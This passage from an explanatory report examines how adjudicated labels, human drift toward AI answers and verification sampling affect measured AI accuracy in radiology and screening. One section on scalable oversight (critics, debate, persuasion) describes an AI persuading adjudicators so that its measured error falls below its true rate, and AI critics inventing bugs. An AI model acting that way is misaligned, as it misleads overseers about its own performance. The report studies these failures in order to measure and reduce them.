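As an AI improves, it needs a more accurate adjudicator to learn anything. The later version was wrong on only 2% of cases, while the human was still wrong on 10%. The even-handed adjudicator, who is right 85% of the time, now makes 153 right corrections and 147 wrong ones, which leaves 194 errors in the labels, hardly fewer than the AI's own 200. With the adjudicator who favours the human, 392 of 563 corrections are wrong and the labels contain 421 errors, so an AI that learned them exactly would get worse. The same adjudicator, with the same habits, produced useful training data in the earlier round.

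A weaker judge can still do well when the answer is plain from the text. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, JEV nearly matched GPT-6 at judging whether evidence supported an answer, but got only 68% of logic puzzles right, compared with GPT-6's 96%. JEV was also more easily misled by elaborate writing. When both answers were written in the same style, it chose the better one 85.4% of the time, but this fell to 76.6% when the worse answer was written more elaborately. GPT-6 fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%.

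One response is to have an AI point out mistakes that the adjudicator might miss. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found that AI critics caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a reviewer into rejecting good code. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

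Another approach is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. Part of the benefit must come from the debaters' quotations, which showed judges parts of the text. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found mixed results when the judge had all the information but was less capable than the debaters. That is closer to the position of an adjudicator who can see the whole case but can't follow the AI's reasoning.

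Both methods rely on true arguments being more convincing than false ones. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The participants were not settling factual disputes, so the study doesn't show how AI arguments would affect an adjudicator. It does suggest that having an AI that explains itself on only one side is risky.

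In the example with the better AI, suppose the AI's explanations persuade the even-handed adjudicator to side with it in half of the cases that would otherwise have gone against it, whether it is right or wrong. The number of wrong labels rises only slightly, from 194 to about 197. But the AI's measured error rate halves from 3.0% to 1.5%, below its true rate of 2%, so the model would appear to developers to have improved.

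### Disputes that a checker can settle

Some tasks avoid most of this because a program can verify the answer. In formal mathematics, an AI writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules, however eloquent the AI is. A person can then accept the result without being able to find or even follow the proof. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

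Software tests are a weaker kind of checker, as the two coding benchmarks show. They cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test, and a correct program can fail because it uses a different function name. Training on test results would reward incomplete fixes that pass and penalise correct ones that fail. These errors would be systematic, much like those of an adjudicator with a consistent bias.

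A simple check can outperform a capable AI judge if it tests the right fact. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, customer-service agents made 11 database changes that company policy prohibited, such as cancelling a booking that had to stand. An AI judge that read the conversations passed at least ten of the 11 episodes, and a stronger judge passed six. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes. A simple rule that compared whether a change should have happened with whether one did also caught all 11. However, the rule requires knowing in advance whether each request should lead to a change, and a live service usually doesn't have that information.

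## What happens when people are retrained toward the AI?

An AI that learns from adjudicated labels can pick up the human's mistakes. People can also pick up the AI's mistakes, through formal training or over months of working beside it. Either way, the human and the AI start to make the same mistakes, and those cases never reach the adjudicator because the two agree.

### How the figures improve while the labels get worse

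In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the human is wrong on 1,000, the AI is wrong on 800, and the even-handed adjudicator decides 85% of disagreements correctly. The human's and the AI's errors are independent at first, so they share 80 errors. Suppose the human then spends a year learning from the AI. The human stops making 320 mistakes on cases the AI gets right, but starts making 320 new ones on cases the AI gets wrong. The human's error rate is still 10% and the AI's is still 8%, but they now share 400 errors.

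| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | 80 | 400 |
| Disagreements | 1,640 | 1,000 |
| AI's measured error | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Human's measured error | 8.9% | 5.7% |
| Wrong labels | 326 | 550 |

A hospital that tracks its adjudications sees only the middle three rows, and all three suggest improvement. The readers agree more often, the adjudicator has 39% less work, and both readers seem more accurate. The hospital does not see that the number of wrong labels has risen by more than two-thirds.

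The labels get worse because the adjudicator was already catching most of the mistakes that the human stopped making, so avoiding those 320 mistakes prevents only 48 wrong labels. The adjudicator also used to catch 85% of the AI mistakes that the human now shares, and these become 272 additional wrong labels. To keep the labels as good as before, the human would have to stop making between five and six mistakes for every AI mistake they adopt.

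Copying the AI can therefore make a reader more accurate while preventing adjudication from finding errors. A human who copied every AI label would cut their error rate from 10% to 8%, but there would be no disagreements to adjudicate. Both readers would have a measured error rate of zero, even though 800 labels would be wrong.

Adjudicators often work in the same department as the readers, so they may drift toward the AI too. If the even-handed adjudicator became the one who favours the AI, the AI's measured error would fall again, from 4.3% to 2.7%, about a third of the true rate. Wrong labels would rise only from 550 to 590, because this adjudicator catches more of the human's remaining mistakes.

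### Three routes to the same answers

The most direct way to retrain people toward the AI is formal training that uses its answers as feedback. A trainee reads a case, looks at the AI's answer, and treats any difference as their own mistake. In the example, the human and the AI initially differ on 1,640 cases, and the AI is wrong on 720 of them. So 44% of the trainee's changes would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

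People can also learn an AI's answers without taking a course. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes Rickard, a clinician at the Toronto children's hospital who treated children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. An AI model was in a silent trial, so it ran on real patients without informing their care, but Rickard began to predict its outputs. Over three years, the share of these children she sent for invasive nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%. SickKids calls this *induced belief revision* and considers it beneficial here because it spared children an unpleasant test. But a silent trial is meant to compare a model with people it hasn't influenced, and this model had influenced Rickard.

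The second route is gradual deference. The AI is usually right, and contesting its answer takes time, so people contest it less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable view of AI. Similarly, a radiologist who must justify each rejected flag in writing, but not each accepted one, has to do more work to disagree with the AI than to agree with it.

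People may also lose skill because the AI does the part of the work they used to practise. Unlike deference, the loss of skill would still affect their answers after they stopped using the AI, at least for a while.

### Lung-clot flags that radiologists stopped rejecting

The largest record of convergence in daily practice comes from Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, who studied 117,063 scans for lung clots, read by nearly 400 radiologists at eight sites of an American hospital system. The sites introduced a clot-detecting AI between 2019 and 2022. When it flagged a scan, radiologists got an alert and a picture with the suspicious area highlighted.

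Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. When the AI found nothing, they diagnosed a clot in 2 to 3% of scans throughout.

The fall could reflect learning, deference, or a wish to avoid blame for missing a clot that the software had flagged. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave the question open.

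Only someone who knows which patients really had clots can tell whether radiologists have learned to recognise good flags or have just become less willing to disagree with the AI. Suppose, for example, that 10 of every 100 flags are false alarms, and that radiologists at first reject 30 flags, including 9 of the false ones. If they learn to recognise good flags, they might still reject those 9, along with only 3 correct flags. If they just become less willing to disagree, they might reject about 4 false flags and 8 correct ones. The rejection rate is 12% in both cases.

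Other figures in the study make the fall harder to interpret. The AI flagged about 11% of scans. If that share had stayed constant, accepting 18 more of every 100 flags would have added almost two clot diagnoses per 100 scans. Yet the rate at which radiologists diagnosed clots showed no discernible change, at about 10% both before and after the AI arrived. Monthly rates varied enough to hide some of the increase, but something besides the radiologists' attitude may also have changed. For example, some sites joined only after the first year, and the 30% and 12% are simple averages across sites.

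Not everyone moved steadily toward the AI. The most sceptical radiologists, at the 95th percentile, rejected about 65% of flags at the start, 30% by the second year, and 50% by the fifth. The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20% to rejecting none, but read only about five of these scans a month, of which the AI flagged roughly one in ten. Someone who sees about six flags a year can easily have no good reason to reject any of them, so a rejection rate of zero doesn't necessarily mean the radiologist was deferring to the AI.

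The study also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to inspect it. Those who inspected the fewest alerts (8%) and those who inspected the most (45%) both rejected about 19% of flags. Radiologists in between, who inspected about a quarter, rejected only 9%. Those who inspected the fewest may have been ignoring the AI, while those who inspected the most may have been checking it closely, so even a rejection rate that looks reasonable doesn't show that radiologists are checking the AI's output.

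### What a second scan can prove

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked at 1,375 patients who had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had originally diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, both found no clot in 54% of the second scans. The AI may have been right about roughly half of these patients from the start, but the second scans don't prove it.

The sample is small, with the published percentages and test statistics consistent with 48 patients. Both readers called the second scan clear in 26 of them. In 15, the radiologist again saw a clot and the AI again did not, and in 7 both saw one. More than 90% of the patients in the full group had no second scan within 30 days. Those who did may have been sicker, or their doctors may have doubted the first diagnosis.

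A larger problem is that clots can dissolve with treatment. A radiologist's diagnosis usually leads to treatment, so a correctly diagnosed clot may be gone by the second scan. In the study, when the radiologist and the AI had both seen a clot on the first scan, they both saw one on only 36% of the second scans. Since even the clots they agreed on often failed to reappear, a clear second scan is weak evidence about who was right when they disagreed.

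The second reading isn't independent either. The radiologist could see the AI's output again, and a radiologist who had learned to trust the AI might now miss a clot that it had missed twice. Nobody checked the cases where both agreed on "no clot", so a shared mistake would go unnoticed, as with any other unchecked agreement.

Patients for whom the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag are a little more informative, since most of them presumably were not treated for a clot. The figures are consistent with 26 such patients having had a second scan. In 17, both readers now saw no clot, which suggests that many of the rejections were correct, although small clots can also clear without treatment. In 8, both readers now saw a clot, which the radiologist may have missed the first time or which may have formed since. Having a panel re-read the first scans, without knowing either reader's original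 finding, would be more informative than the second scans.

The disagreements that Williams and colleagues analysed also became rarer. Between June 2021 and February 2023, the AI's output differed from the final report on 2.1% of 29,492 scans. The odds of a disagreement fell by about 8% per quarter, or roughly 40% over the whole period. If the number of scans was steady, the share with a disagreement fell from about 2.7% to 1.6%.

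The conference abstract doesn't name the health system, but the data are very probably Northwell's. Seven of the eight authors work there, including Goldberg-Stein, who led Northwell's lung-clot audit, and the disagreement rate is almost the same as in that audit. The two datasets may share many scans, so they should not count as separate evidence. The abstract also combines both kinds of disagreement and doesn't report who was right, so learning and deference are equally possible.

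### Do doctors lose skill?

The best-known evidence on lost skill concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

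Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, but only 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

On days with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. A hospital that compared this only with their unaided work from the same period would credit the AI with an improvement of about 3 percentage points. But detection with the AI was 3 points lower than in the doctors' earlier unaided work. If the fall in unaided detection is real, people who have worked with an AI are a misleadingly weak baseline for judging it.

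But the study can't show that the AI caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total colonoscopies rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), suggested that this extra work might explain the result. The newer patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed, because the study measured only how often they found any.

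The more dangerous findings did not decline. The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a loss, but they suggest that any decline mainly affected less serious growths. The centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, but some of that would be due to chance if those centres had begun with an unusually good three months.

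In a 2025 letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues objected to calling the change a simple loss of skill. They argued that when a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other things, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They think this is safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails. Their proposals include regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their own study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

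A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
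|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided detection had clearly changed. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error ruled out a fall in the odds of detection as large as the one in the Polish study, though the two studies measured different things. The inexperienced doctors are harder to judge because they had gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could hide a loss of skill, and because three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

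Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors may have had a temporary lapse because they were still using the AI on other days. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), weakens that explanation. It followed a centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study included 53 doctors and was not randomised. The doctors could also have improved over three years for other reasons.

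*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Two later studies found none, so a lasting loss among experienced doctors looks unproven, though a temporary one remains plausible. None of these studies examined whether the doctors had begun to miss the same growths as the AI, which matters most for adjudication. Doctors who miss more growths at random will disagree with the AI more often, and an adjudicator can correct many of those errors.

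### Mistakes that stay after the AI has gone

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested directly whether people come to share an AI's mistakes. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of invented tissue samples, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. Some had help from a supposed AI, which was right about most samples but always wrong about one kind, with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Anyone who looked carefully could see the right answer.

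In one experiment, 199 people recruited online judged 60 samples, and then everyone judged 25 more without help. The table gives their error rates on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| Group | First 60 samples | Last 25 samples, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI's help at first | 35% | 18% |
| Never had help | 6% | 5% |

Switching the AI off halved the errors, so many of them had come from people deferring to it. But people who had worked with the AI still made more than three times as many of its mistakes as people who had not. They also leaned toward the AI's error on samples it had never judged, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells.

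In a further experiment, participants who started with the AI's advice had an error rate of 37% on the trap samples, which fell only to 33% after the advice was removed. Another group started without the AI and had an error rate of 7%. This rose to 37% once they received the AI's advice, so practising alone first had not protected them. Across both groups, about 81% of participants said they had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

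On the other kinds of sample, errors were rare whether or not people had worked with the AI. In the unaided part of the first experiment, people who had worked with the AI were right on about 94% of the samples that had a correct answer, compared with about 98% for those who had not. An ordinary accuracy test would show this small gap, but not that nearly all the extra errors were the same ones the AI had made.

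The participants were not doctors, the task took minutes, and the unaided test followed immediately. Vicente and Matute note that some people may have needed time to start concentrating again, in which case the effect might disappear by the next day. An experienced radiologist also has years of other cases to weigh against an AI's advice. The experiments show that people can pick up a consistent error from an AI, but not how often professionals do so or how long it lasts.

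Warnings help somewhat. In Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about possible errors and biases also reduced the number of mistakes people carried over. Even with the warning, people who had the AI's help made more errors than people who worked alone.

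### Telling learning from deference

Growing agreement with the AI can be a good sign. If the AI detects faint clots that radiologists tend to overlook, radiologists who learn to see them will agree with it more and miss fewer clots. Withholding that training to keep their errors different from the AI's would be a poor way to protect patients.

Evaluators can detect the difference by having people judge cases with known outcomes while the AI is off, then separating the cases the AI gets right from those it gets wrong. The next table shows the results of this test for several versions of the human in the 10,000-case example.

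| What has happened to the human | Unaided error, all cases | Where the AI is right | Where the AI is wrong | Disagreements in daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1,640 |
| Got better at the task | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1,220 |
| Defers when the AI is visible | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1,000 |
| Absorbed the AI's habits | 10% | 6.5% | 50% | 1,000 |
| Lost skill | 15% | 15% | 15% | 2,060 |

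Disagreements become less frequent in three of these situations, but only one is real improvement. Overall unaided accuracy identifies the person who got better, but it can't distinguish someone who has absorbed the AI's habits from someone who hasn't changed. The column of cases the AI gets wrong can, because there the error rate of the person who absorbed its habits has risen from 10% to 50%. Someone who merely defers does as well as ever without the AI, so hiding its answer until they have recorded their own would restore the check, but this would not help someone who has absorbed its habits.

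The row for lost skill assumes that the person still answers without looking at the AI. But people who have become less sure of themselves may rely on the AI more, and the extra disagreements would then not appear in the records.

Such a test needs enough cases that the AI gets wrong. A random set of 200 would include only about 16. The change in the example would still stand out, because the human would be wrong on about eight of those instead of one or two, but a smaller change could easily go unnoticed. Testers can add more of the AI's errors, as long as they mix them with ordinary cases. They also need results from before the AI arrived, or from similar people who have never used it. Cases that an AI gets wrong are often hard for everyone, so a high human error rate on them doesn't prove that people learned the errors from the AI.

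The adjudication records can partly reveal whether the human has started to share the AI's errors, provided that the software, the patients and the adjudicator's habits have stayed the same. Even if the human in the example stopped making every mistake that the AI doesn't make, the even-handed adjudicator would still catch 612 of the AI's 720 lone errors, and the AI's measured error would be 6.1%. A fall to 4.3% is more than human learning can explain, so the human must have started to share the AI's errors. This is hard to apply in real hospitals, which update their software and change their staff, but a sharp improvement in the score of an AI that nobody has altered is suspicious.

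### Training on what really happened

When people learn from feedback, its source matters. In the original 10,000 cases, with 80 shared errors, each source would contradict the human a different number of times.

| Feedback | Times it contradicts the human | Times it is wrong to do so |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answers | 1,640 | 720 (44%) |
| Labels from the even-handed adjudicator | 890 | 108 (12%) |
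| Verified outcomes | 1,000 | 0 |

Only verified outcomes reveal the 80 shared errors. The other two sources tell the human that those answers were right.

AI-specific training, which mammography researchers have called for, can follow this principle. Before the London arbitration study, Warren and colleagues had readers work through 100 cases that showed the AI's decision, whether the woman had cancer, and where any cancer was. Because the cases include outcomes, readers can learn which kinds of AI marks to believe and which to doubt, not just what the AI tends to flag. Even after this training, the arbitrators weren't good at recognising cancers the AI had caught early, but 100 cases is little training, and the study had no untrained group for comparison.

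Verified outcomes also have drawbacks. They arrive slowly, and in screening most come from healthy women. Hospitals also know most about patients whom someone flagged, because those patients had further tests. A training set built only from these patients would leave out the cases that both readers missed, which neither the AI nor an adjudicator can teach. Adding cancers that appeared later would fill that gap, but only if experts can find a trace of them on the original images. Otherwise, trainees would learn to suspect normal tissue.

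## How can the bias be measured and reduced?

Verified outcomes can be used to retrain a reader and to estimate how many errors adjudication has missed. Checking every case on which the human and the AI agree would take more work than adjudication saves, but a random sample is enough if each sampled case is decided by the best available reference standard and the results are scaled up to all the agreements. The FDA asks for this check on agreements.

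### Checking a sample of the agreements

In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, a hospital randomly selects 400 of the cases on which the human and the AI agree and establishes the truth about each. It does this once when their errors are independent and again after the human has drifted toward the AI.

| | Independent errors | After the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 8,360 | 9,000 |
| Shared errors among them | 80 | 400 |
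| Errors expected in the sample of 400 | about 4 | about 18 |
| Estimate for all agreements | 84 | 405 |
| 95% confidence interval | 23 to 212 | 242 to 632 |

The intervals don't overlap, so the sample would reveal a drift that looked like an improvement in the adjudication records. The sample also corrects most of the error in the AI's score. After the drift, the AI had 430 errors according to the even-handed adjudicator's labels. Adding the estimated 405 shared errors gives 835, close to the true 800.

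Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, ran such a check on a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce known software flaws. A language model examined the materials for each of the 1,507 tasks twice, looking for inconsistencies, and experts settled the 107 tasks on which its two answers differed. The researchers then sampled 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which the answers agreed, deliberately taking more of those where the model had reported a problem. Two reviewers judged each one without seeing the model's answers, and two of the 90 labels were wrong.

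That is 2.2% of the sample, but the estimated rate among all 1,400 agreements is lower. Both errors were among 25 tasks drawn from a group of 149, so the weighted estimate is 149/1,400 × 2/25, or 0.85%, which is about 12 wrong labels. The largest group, 1,134 tasks with no reported problem, had no errors in a sample of 40. By the *rule of three*, finding no errors in *n* cases puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3/*n*, here 7.5%, so as many as 85 labels in that group could still be wrong.

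Checkers make mistakes too, and these distort the estimate more when real errors are rare. If a checker wrongly overturns 1% of correct agreements, the sample of 400 gains about four false errors, which doubles the estimate for independent readers. Rechecking every overturned label would remove many of these, but it can only lower the error count, so some of the upheld labels need rechecking too.

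### How many agreements to check

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many errors the sample contains. About 15 errors are enough to estimate the rate to within roughly half its value in either direction. Finding that many takes about 1,500 cases if 1% of agreements are wrong, and about 15,000 if 0.1% are wrong. In Norway, about 5.5 in every 1,000 women whom both readers cleared had a cancer diagnosis by the end of the next screening round. A sample of 400 cleared women would include about two who were later diagnosed.

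Checkers can focus on cases where shared errors seem likely, such as those on which both readers were unsure. This finds more errors to correct, but may not make the estimate of the total number of shared errors more precise. If the doubtful tenth of the 8,360 agreements contained half of the 80 shared errors, splitting the 400 checks equally between doubtful and ordinary cases would find about 11 errors instead of four. But each error found among the ordinary cases would count as about 38 errors in the estimate, and the margin of error would stay almost the same.

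*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with language models' exam answers, grouped by the models' stated confidence. With 200 checked answers, the typical error in one model's estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when every group got the same number of checks and 2.5 points when larger groups got more. Even badly wrong confidence scores would not bias the estimate, because they were used only to group the answers.

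A sample of cases chosen for their difficulty can't replace a random sample unless the researchers know each case's chance of selection. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of language models' political leanings, handled this by drawing half of its human-checked pairs at random and half from the pairs on which two AI judges differed most. The random half shows how the judges usually perform, and the other half tests them on hard cases.

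### Testing the adjudicator

To measure how often the adjudicator sides with the wrong reader, a hospital can mix in *seeded cases*, which are disagreements whose true answer it already knows. It needs some in which the human was wrong and some in which the AI was wrong. Sampling agreements doesn't show how often the adjudicator makes this mistake.

The adjudicator who favours the human decided 588 of the 1,640 disagreements for the AI, a total that can't by itself show which reader is better. Suppose that the seeded cases show the adjudicator siding with the AI in 60% of the disagreements where the AI is right (*qA*), and with the human in 95% of those where the human is right (*qH*). If *D* is the number of disagreements, then:

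**cases where only the human was wrong = (AI's wins − *D*(1 − *qH*)) / (*qA* + *qH* − 1)**

That gives (588 − 82)/0.55 = 920, the true number. The AI alone was wrong on the other 720, so it is the better reader after all.

In practice, the seeded cases only estimate the two rates. With 100 seeds in which the human was wrong, the confidence interval for *qA* runs from about 50% to 70%. The answer then lies anywhere between about 780 and 1,130, and a figure below 820 would make the human the better reader. With 400 such seeds, the interval is about 850 to 1,010. (Uncertainty about *qH* would widen both intervals.)

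The denominator, *qA* + *qH* − 1, measures how well the adjudicator distinguishes correct labels from incorrect ones. It is 1 for a perfect adjudicator and 0 for one who guesses. When it is close to 0, small errors in the estimated rates produce large errors in the result. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen correction, and evaluators of language models now apply it to AI judges.

Correcting labels with old error rates can fail badly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that, on biology questions, one AI judge scored 0.09 on this scale when grading one model's answers and 0.38 when grading another's. Using the same rates for both models could make the better one look worse, with apparently high confidence. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about agents, since a judge's error rates can depend on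 the kind of behaviour it grades. Error rates estimated with seeds from last year's AI may therefore be wrong for this year's adjudications.

Seeded cases should also be as hard as real disagreements. A hospital that seeds only obvious tumours will overestimate its adjudicators' accuracy. Adjudicators who recognise a test case may also take more care over it. Past disagreements with known outcomes are a good source of such cases.

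Having a second adjudicator repeat some decisions is easier than testing adjudicators on cases with known answers, because nobody needs to know the truth. Two even-handed adjudicators who are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors, will disagree on about a quarter of cases. If they disagree on only a tenth, they may be more than 85% accurate, or they may share a bias. Distinguishing these explanations requires cases with known answers.

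### What hiding the AI costs

If adjudicators don't know which answer came from the AI, they can't favour it or hold it to a higher standard because of its source. They should also see the two answers in random order. When *JEV-as-a-Judge* reversed the order of 1,850 pairs of answers, JEV changed its choice on 95 of them.

A passage's stated source can have a larger effect. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and language models chose which passage better matched a literary style. Swapping the authorship labels moved people's choices 13.7 percentage points toward passages labelled human, and the models' choices 34.3 points. An AI adjudicator may therefore need to be blinded to the source even more than a person.

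Other clues can have similar effects. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tests a system that checks the numbers in AI-written papers by recalculating them. In an early audit, AI auditors could see the steps of each recalculation. A second audit, which hid those steps, disagreed with 17 of the 40 errors reported in the first. *HOLogicBench* (2026) doesn't treat its human review as a measure of accuracy because the reviewer could see an AI annotator's annotations throughout. For 57 of 64 outputs, the reviewer and the AI agreed on whether there was a definite error.

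Hiding whether an answer came from a human or the AI is hard when their answers look different. To blind the London arbitrators, Warren and colleagues would have had to add written comments to the AI's boxes or reduce the human readers' notes and sketches to plain boxes like the AI's. The second option would have discarded reasons that might have helped the arbitrators.

A common format can work, though. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists received a diagnosis from either a junior colleague or an AI and tried to guess which. They guessed correctly in 26.8% of 1,519 cases, wrongly in 24.9%, and were unsure in the rest, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Asking adjudicators to guess the source is a simple way to test whether blinding has worked.

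Blinding also hides useful information. In Strasbourg, knowing the source helped radiologists correct errors. The improved AI was wrong on 2% of cases and right in 84% of disagreements, so an adjudicator who couldn't decide would do best to side with it.

An adjudicator who uses the AI's reputation to settle a case can't use the result to test that reputation. One solution is to record two decisions. The adjudicator first rules without knowing which reading came from the AI, and that ruling helps to measure the accuracy of the human and the AI. The hospital then reveals the sources, and the adjudicator makes a final decision for the patient. This takes longer, so the hospital might do it only for a random share of disagreements.

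### Combining a few checked cases with many labels

A hospital can also use a small verified sample to correct the average of all its labels, with a method called *prediction-powered inference*. For each case in the sample, the hospital subtracts the original label from the true one. It then adds the average of these differences to the average of all its original labels.

The AI's error rate after the human's drift is 4.3%, based on the even-handed adjudicator's labels. Suppose the hospital verifies 400 cases drawn at random from all 10,000. The AI is wrong on 33 of them, but the adjudicated labels show only 18 errors. The labels miss a net 15 errors in 400 cases, or 3.75 percentage points, and adding this to 4.3% gives a corrected error rate of 8.05%. The 33 verified errors alone would have given 8.25%. Using the larger set of adjudicated labels as well reduces the expected margin of error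 only from about 2.7 percentage points to 2.3.

Arawjo (2026) built the method into a free software package that requires at least 15 human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports that running statistical tests directly on an AI judge's scores produced too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with people, probably because a very consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias can look statistically significant.

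An AI judge may reduce the need for human labels only slightly, or not at all. Choi and colleagues compared having people check answers directly with using human labels to calibrate an AI judge through a Rogan–Gladen-type correction. On a text benchmark, the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings of a judge with a model under test, even if it could grade unlimited answers. It never did so on a benchmark with images. Some judges that matched the answer key most of the time accepted too many wrong answers to be useful.

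### Estimating errors without a reference standard

*Latent-class models* estimate every reader's error rate from the answers alone. They represent the truth as a hidden yes or no and each reader by a sensitivity and a specificity, with values fitted to best reproduce the observed pattern of answers. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979.

Two readers are too few to estimate how accurate each one is. Their yes-or-no answers form four combinations, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns: the share of true cases, two sensitivities and two specificities. With a third reader who judges every case, there are seven numbers and seven unknowns. An adjudicator doesn't count as the third reader, because they see only the disagreements. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two readers can be enough if they judge two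 populations with different shares of true cases and are equally accurate in both. Readers may not be equally accurate in a specialist clinic and a screening programme, because disease is often more advanced at the clinic and therefore easier to spot.

All of this assumes that the readers' errors are independent once the truth is known. Suppose that a second human, who has never worked with the AI, reads all 10,000 cases and is wrong on 10% of them independently of the others. The table shows what a latent-class model would conclude. (It assumes that half of the cases are positive and that each reader errs equally often on both kinds.)

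| Reader | True error | Estimate before the drift | Estimate after the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human who works with the AI | 10% | 10% | 6.4% |
| AI | 8% | 8% | 4.2% |
| Human who has never worked with it | 10% | 10% | 13.3% |

Under the independence assumption, the model can explain extra agreement only as higher accuracy. The 400 errors that the human and the AI share therefore raise their estimated accuracy, and the only independent reader gets the lowest estimate. The model still fits the data perfectly, so a statistician who checked the fit would not detect the problem.

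More elaborate models allow errors to coincide, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different assumptions about how errors coincide fitted the data equally well and gave different sensitivities and specificities. Adding more AI readers may not help either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

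*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that if models' errors can coincide in any way, their answers are compatible with any share of true cases from 0% to 100%. Outside evidence about the models' accuracy narrows this range. For example, if an AI flags 10% of cases, and tests elsewhere have established that its sensitivity is at least 80% and its specificity at least 95%, then between 5.3% and 12.5% of the cases must be true. This range is still wide, but it holds however the models' errors overlap.

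### Counting the cases that both readers missed

*Capture–recapture* comes from counting wild animals. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. If the share is small, the lake must hold many more fish than they marked. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from their registers.

With a human and an AI as the two catches, the estimated number of true cases is the number the human found times the number the AI found, divided by the number both found. Suppose there are 100 true cases, and the human finds 80 and the AI finds 85. If their misses are independent, they find 68 of the same cases, and the estimate is 80 × 85/68 = 100. Together they have found 97 cases, so the estimated number missing is three, which is correct.

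If they tend to miss the same cases, they might find 78 of the same cases. The estimate is then 80 × 85/78, or about 87, which is also the number they found between them. The estimate therefore leaves out the 13 cases that both missed.

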